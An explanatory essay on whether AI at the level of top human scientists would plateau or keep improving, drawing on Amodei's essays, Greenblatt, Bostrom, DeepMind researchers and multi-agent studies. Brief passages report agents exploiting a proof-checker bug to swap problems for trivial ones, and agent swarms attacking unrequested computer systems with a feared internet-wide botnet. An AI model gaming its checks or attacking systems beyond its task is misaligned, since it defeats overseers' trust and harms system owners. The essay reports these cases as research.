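# Whether AI as able as the greatest human scientists would stop near that level or keep improving

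## The claim that genius-level AI would bring a large but bounded change

Genius-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches or beats top human experts in most intellectual fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Several companies are trying to build it, mainly by enlarging large language models, programs that learn first by predicting text and then through further training on tasks. Researchers disagree about how close the companies are, and at least as much about what would follow. Some expect systems of about that ability to spend years speeding up science, medicine and the economy. Others expect such systems to design much stronger successors soon after they arrive. AI would then pass the genius level on its way to superintelligence, a system or group of systems far more able than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

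Much of the argument goes back to an essay that Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei wanted to describe how good the future could be if nothing went badly wrong, so he had to say how able the AI would be and how fast it would change things.

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses the term "powerful AI" because he dislikes "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He means a model, or several models working together, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write very good novels. It has every tool that a person working remotely has, such as a keyboard, video and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable people. It can complete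 tasks that take weeks on its own, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The number and speed of the AI's copies would matter as much as its ability. The computers that trained the model could then run millions of copies of it, working separately or together, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"; a plainer name is genius-level population. Even a million copies would do the thinking of 10 million people if they ran at 10 times human speed, or of 100 million people at 100 times.

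Amodei forecasts the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He sets aside the question of when that would be, though he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecast falls between two extremes. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run, however clever the people in charge. He finds it equally implausible to claim that better-than-human intelligence would add almost nothing, on the grounds that real-world data or social obstacles already set the pace of progress. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner.

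Amodei guesses that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. His bound is looser than this guess suggests, because he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Over a decade, those two come to the same average rate, but the longer period leaves time for experiments that have to follow one another. Running more experiments in parallel doesn't shorten such a sequence.

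### Footnote 10

In his tenth footnote, Amodei discusses what the geniuses would do about AI itself. He attaches it to a passage about factors other than intelligence that limit progress. There, he expects these factors to constrain intelligence heavily at first. Over time, he expects intelligence to find more and more ways around them, but never to remove them entirely.

In the footnote Amodei grants that people will probably use powerful AI to create even more powerful AI. He expects the effect to be smaller than one might imagine because of what he calls decreasing marginal returns to intelligence, meaning that each further increase in intelligence speeds a task up by less than the last. He writes that "AI will continue to get smarter quickly", but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what this achieves, and that those factors matter most for the speed of science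 outside AI.

This is a claim of limited effect, meaning that AI systems keep becoming more able but the extra ability speeds up the outside world only a little. It differs from a capability plateau, in which systems stop improving, or nearly stop, around the level of the best humans. For example, if doctors can judge a drug only by watching patients for a year, a system far above the genius level might design a better drug, but testing it would still take a year, even if the system improved every month.

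Readers often still misread the footnote as a prediction of a plateau. One commenter inferred that Amodei expected AI to become only two or three times as smart as the smartest human. Another, in the 2026 LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, took him to mean that AI's gains in intelligence run into steep diminishing returns early on. The mistake is easy to make because "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" can mean either that extra intelligence helps less and less with a task or that extra effort adds less and less intelligence. Only the first meaning is compatible with AI that keeps getting smarter quickly.

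### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on Amodei's essay soon after it came out. Greenblatt understood it to describe 5 to 10 years with about a million AIs that are a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps a hundred times faster. Greenblatt saw no argument for why progress would stop there instead of continuing to AIs that are radically smarter, faster and more numerous than people, and added that if Amodei thought humans would deliberately slow AI down, it would be good to say so.

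He also thought that Amodei was forecasting the wrong things. Greenblatt wanted to know what would happen to energy and industrial production if people let things go as fast as possible, and whether AI could quickly develop nanotechnology, because he thought the answers would settle most of what Amodei discussed. If AI beat top human experts in 2027 and those in control went ahead at full speed, he expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. He also thought that computers could become over a million times more efficient, and that many problems nobody can now compute would then be solvable with far more computation.

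The charge that Amodei has AI stopping near genius level is not quite right, since in footnote 10 he describes it improving throughout. A commenter pointed this out in reply to Greenblatt, but also disagreed with the footnote. The commenter accepted that there may be hard limits, but saw no way to be confident that none of the bottlenecks can be sped up or bypassed, when AI would put many times more intellectual labour into each one than civilisation has spent on any topic.

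That version of the objection does apply to Amodei's essay. Amodei accepts that intelligence finds ways around obstacles, so he and Greenblatt disagree about how fast this happens and how far it goes. But Amodei makes his case about speed by imagining what a fixed population of geniuses could do in biology, then extends the result to much smarter systems in a footnote. That extension needs its own argument. However, Greenblatt was describing what is possible at full speed, while Amodei was trying to describe what would probably happen. Greenblatt's ten-billion-fold increase in energy within eight years also assumes that factories and power plants can multiply at an unprecedented rate.

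Not everyone at Anthropic agreed with Amodei. One employee who joined the discussion thought the essay was an honest account of Amodei's beliefs, but gave a 30 to 40 percent chance that things like Dyson spheres (structures that capture a star's entire energy output) would come within the 5 to 10 years, if powerful AI were built with roughly current methods.

Amodei also hints in the essay at the human slowdown that Greenblatt had asked about. In another footnote, he says that some readers will find his forecast tame, but that tame is good for society, because the pace he describes is probably close to the most that people can absorb without extreme turbulence. This gives a second reason to expect bounded change, unrelated to experiments or returns to intelligence.

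### Four separate questions

Amodei and Greenblatt agree on more than their exchange suggests. Four questions get tangled in it:

1. Does genius-level AI arrive at all? Amodei assumed that it does and Greenblatt did not dispute it, but other critics do.
2. Do AI systems keep gaining ability after that? A capability plateau would mean no. Amodei and Greenblatt both say yes.
3. Does AI research done by AI make those gains come faster and faster? Amodei's "quickly" leaves this open.
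4. How much does the extra ability change the world? Amodei expected little beyond what the geniuses would do anyway, and Greenblatt expected an enormous amount.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. Systems could keep improving for decades at a steady pace, without accelerating. The gains could also accelerate sharply and still do little for a field where every result depends on a slow experiment. People often apply evidence to the wrong question. A chart of models getting better at programming is evidence about whether systems keep gaining ability, and perhaps about whether the gains accelerate, but it does not show how much faster anyone will cure Alzheimer's disease.

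People might hold AI near some level by law or agreement even though the technology would allow much more. Someone who saw only the measured abilities of released systems could easily mistake this deliberate limit for a technical plateau.

### Self-improvement and the three forms of superintelligence

The idea that AI would improve itself is much older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent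 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

This process, in which AI systems design and train successors that then do the same, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good's argument gives a reason to expect a series of improvements, but it does not show how large they would be, so it does not justify his word "unquestionably". Recursive self-improvement could level off or look like an explosion, depending on how much ability each generation adds and how long it takes to build. Suppose that each generation adds half as much ability as the one before. The gains then run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, however long the series continues. Suppose instead that every generation adds the same amount but takes half as long to build as the one before, starting from twelve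 months. In theory, any number of generations would then fit into two years, until a shortage of chips or electricity broke the pattern.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" for processes that differ in how much humans still do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Having engineers direct AI systems that write most of the code does not meet that standard, though those engineers may already be working much faster than before. Progress can therefore accelerate well before recursive self-improvement in the strict sense begins.

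Good's argument starts with a machine far more capable than any human. Genius-level AI would be less capable, but it may be enough for the argument, since Amodei's list of fields includes programming, mathematics and engineering, the skills that go into building AI. A population of genius-level AIs would be a very large AI research staff from its first day. It is less clear whether the AIs would have enough computing power to do research. The copies run on the same computers that trained the model, so a company that fills them with researchers has none left for those researchers' experiments, unless it has more computers elsewhere.

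In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group or system across many very general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and animals such as chimpanzees or dolphins.

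Genius-level AIs would have the advantages of speed and number from the start, so the dispute over whether AI would stop near the level of the best humans is only about quality. Even if quality did plateau there, AI would be far more powerful than a human genius. The world would still have to deal with millions of geniuses working at up to a hundred times human speed, which is arguably already superintelligence by Bostrom's definitions.

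Number helps most with problems that people can split into parts and work on side by side, such as searching a long list of candidate drugs. Speed helps when the steps of a long chain of reasoning must be done in order. Neither is enough for a problem that needs an idea no human mind can hold, just as adding chimpanzees does not produce algebra. But Bostrom also argues that any one of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. On that view, the population of geniuses would reach the third form, quality, by doing research, which is Good's argument with a lower starting point.

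### How Amodei's position moved from 2024 to 2026

Amodei put self-improvement in a footnote in October 2024, but near the front of *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). There he repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI almost word for word, then reports that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic and so substantially speeds up work on the next generation of systems. He thought that one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself in only one or two years.

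Amodei also describes more capable systems than the geniuses he wrote about in 2024. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and later in the essay he writes of billions of intelligences that are much smarter than humans at everything. He does not say how long the earlier systems would take to become the later ones. Yet he still expects about a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. Much smarter AI with roughly the same effect on science is what one would expect from footnote 10.

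Amodei has a new worry, that the leader in AI will gain a runaway advantage because each generation can help build the next, and that rivals will find it hard to catch up. This fits less easily with the claim that ability above the genius level would achieve little, since a runaway lead in ability would then hardly matter. Both claims can be true if returns differ from one activity to another. A small advantage in intelligence over an opponent may decide a cyberattack or a military campaign, but even much greater intelligence does not make cells divide faster. In that case, the claim of limited effect covers science and medicine, and extending it to conflict would need further argument.

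In January he still rejected a deliberate limit. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back. He thought at most a slight slowdown was possible, in which democracies would deny their rivals chips and use a lead of a few years to build more carefully.

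*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) is mainly about legislation. Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI to improve predictably with more computing power, held for only another year or two. He warned that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might not be far off, and on these he referred readers to Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement. He now wanted binding rules, modelled on aviation, that would let the authorities block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic's position was that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

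By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He says that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm, no better aligned with what people want, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

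Amodei concluded that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, but not halt, and he expected progress still to feel fast. He hoped to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and to spend that time making them safe. His view of the benefits had hardly changed. He still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, although he now thought that AI was improving much faster than before.

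*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the proposal more specific in November. It outlines legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

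Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the 50 to 85. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total twelve weeks, and the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step.

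## Whether human genius is a natural limit on ability

Häggström's six further generations of Claude would change little if none could be much more able than the best humans. Amodei and Greenblatt both assume they could be. Measurements of AI systems are relevant, but much of the argument is theoretical, about how brains compare with computers and how far a system can get by learning from people.

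### The narrow human range

Human brains work under tight limits. A brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. People start with almost no knowledge and have a few decades to learn. A large data centre can draw several million times as much power as a brain, and its chips switch billions of times a second. AI doesn't share the limits that shaped human ability, so it would be a coincidence if it stopped improving near the level of the greatest human scientists.

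People also differ widely within those limits. A great mathematician's brain is about the same size as anyone else's and made of the same kinds of cells, yet a great mathematician proves theorems that most people could not follow after years of study. If small variations on one design make that much difference, a different design with far more resources could presumably go further. On this view, the gap between an average person and a genius is small compared with the range of possible minds, and AI that kept improving would soon cross it.

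The differences between people may be weaker evidence than they look. Most mutations that affect the brain do harm, so the ablest people may carry fewer of them. Their ability would then show roughly the best that the human design can do, but little about what is possible beyond it. Another objection is that natural selection favoured intelligence until more of it brought no further benefit. But selection favoured extra brain tissue only if it led to more surviving children, despite the extra food it required and the more dangerous births. That has little to do with whether extra thinking helps to design a chip. Neither objection affects the comparison of energy and speed, but that comparison shows only that the best human brain is not a physical maximum. It does not show that anyone knows how to build something better, or what doing so would cost.

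The most thorough treatment of the whole question is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by 14 researchers, nearly all at Google DeepMind. They include Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of the most intelligent agent possible. The paper lists advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. An AI system can read several books in seconds, think faster or along many lines at once, and hold far more in working memory. It can move to a better computer and copy itself exactly, including everything it has learned, and its copies can pool what each learns afterwards. People benefit from faster computers too, but less.

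Hutter's theory treats intelligence as average performance over all the tasks a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. The human level has no special place on that scale. The ideal agent cannot be computed, but programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues add that crude approximations need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily, so room to improve far beyond the human level does not mean that improvement will be quick.

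### The ceiling from human data

A language model that learned only from human writing might end up knowing what people know and reasoning no better than the best writers.

Part of the worry is that models are growing faster than the supply of new text, which Genewein and colleagues call the data wall. They cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Video and audio would last longer. Models that train naively on their own output tend to level off or get worse. But a shortage of text would stop progress at whatever level models had reached when it began, and there is no particular reason that level would be near human ability.

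The quality of human text does limit what a model can learn by imitation, because nobody has written down what a mind far beyond the best experts would say. This is a better argument for a plateau at genius level than any argument about brains. Even so, predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A table of melting points records what happened in a laboratory, and a model that could predict the missing entries would have to understand chemistry better than the clerk who typed the table. A model that has read every field can also connect results that no single expert knows. These effects probably let imitation take a system somewhat past any individual, but they give little reason to expect it to go much further.

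The stronger reply is that systems can also learn by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely, so nobody needs to have solved the problem before. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way, by playing against itself. At each turn it searched ahead and found moves better than its first guess. Training then taught it to guess those moves first, so later searches started from better guesses. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve similarly, by using extra computing power to find better answers and then training the next model on them. If that works, the data wall would slow progress but not stop it.

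Trial and error requires a way to check each attempt, so the reply is weaker where checking is slow or depends on human judgement. A proof checker can usually judge a mathematical proof quickly, but a drug trial may take a year, and it may take a decade to learn whether a research programme was worth starting. People have to assess essays and political judgements themselves, and they cannot reliably reward an answer whose merit they cannot see, so human ability becomes a limit again.

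Even a mechanical check can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem: nobody knows how to measure general ability above the human level well enough, and fast enough, to train on the result. They suggest using contests between systems, tests written by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress, although feedback on open-ended goals is rare.

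Computing power is a further limit. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a summary that accompanies *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, reports that trial-and-error training of language models scales much worse than the initial training on text. More computing power still helps, but each gain needs a larger increase.

The limit on AI ability will probably differ from field to field. Systems could go far past the best humans in mathematics and programming, where work is easy to check, but stay much closer to them in fields where only people or slow experiments can judge the results. That would be neither a general plateau nor superintelligence. Much would then depend on how well skill carries over from the easily checked fields to the rest, which arguments from principle cannot settle.

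### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner proposes a different ceiling, in which systems trained mainly on human writing are confined to the concepts in it. In his view, they can combine ideas such as force, gene and probability in new ways, faster than anyone, but they cannot form a new basic concept from raw observations as people once did. *From AGI to ASI*, which Lerchner co-wrote, calls this the abstraction barrier.

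They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity to start from. They regard most of AI's results so far, such as new theorems and protein structures, as discoveries within frameworks that people supplied.

The thought experiment sets a very high bar, since no person in 1650 could have arrived at general relativity either. Getting there took more than two centuries after Newton and concepts from many people. A fair comparison would give the model and a human genius the same starting knowledge and test which gets further in one step. The model might do worse, but the thought experiment does not show that it would.

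The theoretical basis for the barrier is also weaker than the example. Lerchner argues that computation manipulates symbols, and that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces this reasoning to earlier philosophers, including John Searle, and treats it as an argument about whether computers can be conscious. Someone can accept the argument about consciousness and still expect an unconscious system to find useful concepts. If a program that compresses telescope data finds a quantity that makes every orbit easy to predict, the quantity works whether or not the program experiences anything.

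A more practical form of the barrier is that new concepts have to be tested against the world, and experiments take time. Genewein and colleagues expect that, if this matters, it could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science. AI could then still improve past the genius level, but slowly. The researchers also think the remedy may be to change methods and build systems that learn from sensor data and from acting in the world.

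### Rising costs

Each step up may also need far more computing power than the last. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a model's error has taken a million times as much computing power, and that halving it again would take another millionfold increase. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases, so at this rate each tenfold increase cuts the error by only about 11 percent.

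How serious this is depends on how fast computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips get about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these give roughly a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. If all of it went into training, each halving of error in Ord's relationship would take about six years. Nobody knows how much a halving would improve ability. A small cut in error can make the difference between a proof that fails at one step and a proof that holds. Ord's relationship also has no bend at the human level. It predicts a slowdown that starts early and continues, which could leave AI below, at or above that level.

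The same is true of three other frictions on DeepMind's list:

- Money, energy and chips may run short. Income from AI could pay for more of them, and better algorithms reduce the need, but Genewein and colleagues think this could be a major bottleneck if progress depends only on scale.
- Large neural networks may prove to be the wrong method. They accept that simply enlarging the original recipe would not suffice, but expect that researchers may be able to keep adding to it.
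- Research gets harder as a field matures. They consider this perhaps only a minor friction, because a company could multiply its artificial researchers far faster than a country can train human ones.

### Which frictions would have to be hard blocks

The last friction on the list is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or a backlash after accidents. Because people can choose the level at which it applies, it is the only friction that could by itself hold AI near genius level for a reason connected with that level. Genewein and colleagues doubt that competing countries would manage it, though Amodei's recent change of mind shows that views on this can change quickly.

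They write that, without a deliberate limit, AI would stall exactly at human level only if several frictions turned out to be hard blocks. They do not say which combination would do this, but the arguments above suggest one. The data wall could hold a single system at that level only if the Evaluation Problem were also a hard block, since good enough checks would let the system generate its own training material. The abstraction barrier could do so only if no change of method got around it. Groups of systems could still go further unless the resources for running more copies ran out or the copies worked together badly.

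They therefore consider it implausible that progress would stall exactly at human level, though they grant that the abstraction barrier gives the idea some support. They think AI is more likely either to level off before human level or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. They say this with low confidence, and they leave aside an intelligence explosion, which they cannot rule out and which would speed up that transition.

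Their "human level" is the median person on most cognitive tasks, well below a Nobel Prize winner. Their superintelligence is a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Genius-level AI lies between the two, so a smooth passage from one to the other would pass through it. But their reasoning fits the median better than the genius, because AI has no obvious reason to stall at the ability of an average person, whereas a ceiling set by human data would be close to the best that people have written. A stall at genius level is therefore somewhat less implausible than a stall at the median, at least for single systems.

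### The collective route

Genewein and colleagues also argue that progress could continue even if single systems stall. Computing power would probably keep growing, so companies could run more copies every year. The copies could divide up problems as firms and research institutes do, and could also organise themselves in ways that people can't. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AI chief executive could in a fairly literal sense talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues think it likely, "at least in a quantitative sense", that large enough groups would outperform human institutions even if no member exceeded human ability. They leave open how much groups would gain and on which problems.

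Any large group has to spend effort on coordination. Ten agents that all talk to each other have 45 channels between them, and a million have about 500 billion. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that structured coordination helps groups of agents to scale, because overhead from communication and duplicated work can otherwise grow with the number of agents. A chain of command cuts the number of channels to just under one per agent, but each layer has to summarise what it passes on, and summaries lose information.

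*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the broadest test of these drawbacks. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and models from three companies. Every configuration had the same tools and total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team under a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On planning problems, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Once a single agent could already do more than about 45 percent of a task set, adding agents generally lowered performance. Teams also amplified errors, 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and then pooled their results, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work.

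These results are evidence against the idea that more agents are always better, but they weaken the case for the collective route less than they seem to. The total computing budget was fixed, so adding agents left each one with less computing power, whereas the collective route assumes that the budget grows and a thousand copies get a thousand times as much. The 45 percent threshold may even support the collective route, since a group matters most on problems that a single member usually fails. The planning result is a stronger objection, since extra members don't help with steps that must be done in order.

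Shared mistakes may be the more serious problem. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so asking thirty of them is less informative than asking thirty independent experts. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates the effect with a formula adapted from survey statistics. If N agents give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. With ρ at 0.5, thirty copies are worth about 1.9 independent agents and a million copies about 2. As long as ρ stays constant, the group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent agents.

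Researchers tested teams of up to thirty copies of a model, mostly small open models. The copies answered questions alone, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing the others'. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies were worth only about 1.2 independent ones, and they agreed almost completely even before seeing each other's answers. On word problems with free numerical answers, thirty copies were worth about 6 independent ones when each reconsidered its own answer, but only 1.8 when they debated, because debate made them conform. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing different models overcame the limit on what extra copies added.

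Other studies have similar findings. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two different agents match or beat sixteen identical ones on seven sets of tasks. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that when agents propose ideas on open-ended topics, each extra agent adds fewer new ideas. It attributes this to the agents' shared training and their drift towards consensus, rather than to a lack of ideas left to find. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), more varied groups usually did better on average but were more likely to lose the best member's initial answer. When no member started with the right answer, the gain rose steadily with diversity, in human groups as well as in groups of models. People would most want a genius-level population for problems that no one can yet solve.

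Most of these experiments measure how much is gained when many agents tackle the same question, whereas a research institute gives its members different questions. A thousand identical programmers who each write a different part of a system are not redundant. Copies can also diverge. Genewein and colleagues suggest giving one copy the equivalent of many lifetimes of simulated experience in a speciality, then copying that specialist as often as needed. They concede that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial and that most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Human institutions waste effort as well. Ringelmann, whose name is in Bertalanič and Fortuna's title, found over a century ago that people pull less hard on a rope as more of them join in.

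A large number of copies of a genius-level system would probably outperform any human institution on work that divides into parts with checkable results, such as writing software or searching for proofs. They would have much less of an advantage on work that depends on an idea none of them is inclined to have. They are also likely to miss the same errors when they check each other's work. Using models from different companies would help, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and those models learn from much the same text.

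## Whether ability beyond genius level would speed progress much

A million geniuses working on Alzheimer's disease would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Smarter AI would wait for the same experiments unless it found a way to need fewer. The value of ability beyond genius level therefore depends on what would be slowing the geniuses down.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

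An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, the gain from adding one more while everything else stays the same, is zero. Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much faster or better a task gets done when whoever does it is more intelligent and everything else stays the same. He lists five things that could run short, as planes do in this example.

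The speed of physical processes limits how fast experiments can run. Cell cultures can take weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A lack of data can limit progress too. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

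Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If the error doubled every month, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten months, and a millionfold improvement by about twenty. Laws, habits and governments can slow progress too. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Physical law is the last limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

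Physical law sets absolute limits, but today's technology is often far from them. Greenblatt called his millionfold figure for computers conservative, and another participant in that discussion calculated that Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip uses about ten million times the minimum energy. Amodei suggests that researchers might get around the other limits by learning from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or by finding a country willing to host trials with less bureaucracy.

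### A ten-year research programme

In a hypothetical ten-year research programme, thinking takes 40 percent of the time, and experiments and waiting take the other 60 percent. The table shows the effects of faster thinking and of fewer experiments, assuming that the experiments run one after another and take equally long.

| Researchers | Thinking (years) | Experiments and waiting (years) | Total (years) |
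| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 times faster, half as many experiments | 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 100 times faster, a tenth as many experiments | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

If a research project takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments, thinking a hundred times faster saves almost four years. Going from a hundred to a thousand times faster saves only another 13 days, so genius-level AI would already have nearly all the gains from speed. Halving the number of experiments, however, saves three more years. The dispute is therefore over whether greater intelligence would reduce the time spent on experiments.

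Faster thinking alone could not give this programme even the tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts for biology. The researchers would have to cut the experimental part by 84 percent to finish in one year, and by 99 percent to finish in a tenth of a year. A whole field can also speed up by running more programmes side by side. Amodei relies on this, and thinks that many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology do not depend on one another.

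The 40 percent is also only an illustration, and for some discoveries thinking took up a much larger share of the time. Biologists have known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, a natural defence against viruses, but Amodei notes that it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. Unavoidable experiments took up few of those years. He also observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the key discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and infers that skill matters more than luck. This is good evidence that biology is short of insight today. It is weaker evidence that ability beyond genius level would help, because a million geniuses would probably have noticed the use for CRISPR within weeks, leaving a more capable system little delay to remove.

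### The interview with Ross Douthat

Amodei applied the same reasoning to systems above the genius level in *Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?* (2026), an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology. He said that at some point researchers just have to try things, and that they have to comply with the laws on new medicines or get them changed. He thought the ceiling on useful intelligence was extremely high in chess and Go, but that many more things limit its usefulness in the real world. He allowed that AI might go above the genius level, but found talk of making an AI god from a moon's worth of computers a little sensationalistic and beside the point.

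A critic argued in a 2026 forum post that Amodei "probably doesn't believe in superintelligence". Several people replied that 100 million fast geniuses already count as a superintelligence under the usual definitions, so Amodei must believe in it but expect less from it. The critic admitted to using the word loosely for a set of beliefs, including that vastly greater intelligence can quickly overcome obstacles that would delay people for decades. After this clarification, the two sides still disagreed about such obstacles.

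One reply called Amodei's view extremely overconfident because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data and laboratories, and because it would be surprising if the returns to intelligence ran out close to the human level. That is a fair objection to certainty, but Amodei's argument can hold without human thinking being nearly perfect, as long as thinking stops being the slow part. In the ten-year programme, a hundredfold gain in speed is enough for that.

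### Ways to shrink the experimental part

The most direct way greater intelligence could speed progress is through better choice of experiments. Suppose that a thousand explanations of a disease are equally likely and that each experiment gives a yes or a no. A researcher who tests the explanations one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average, while one who designs each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs about ten. No researcher, however intelligent, can reliably get below ten, because each answer supplies at most one bit of information. Amodei accepts that AI would choose experiments better, but he still expects some minimum number of rounds. How far human scientists are from that minimum probably varies a lot between fields, and nobody has measured it across science.

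New instruments can lower the minimum number of experiments. An experiment with a thousand distinguishable outcomes could in principle settle the same question in one go. Much of the progress in biology has come from tools of this kind, such as gene sequencing and better microscopes, so greater ability might matter more for making new tools than for using existing ones.

Some critics put more weight on simulation. One argued that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so once they are settled, experiments only save computation. Others answered that the laws don't specify the starting conditions, and that nobody could learn what a dog is from physics alone. The critic agreed that simulating a human body atom by atom would be impractical, and argued instead that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do.

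Better thinking early in research can shorten slow steps later, such as clinical trials. Amodei says that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large study can measure so small a benefit reliably. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about two would have been enough. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because ageing takes decades, but he hopes that better experiments on cells and animals could replace some of the waiting.

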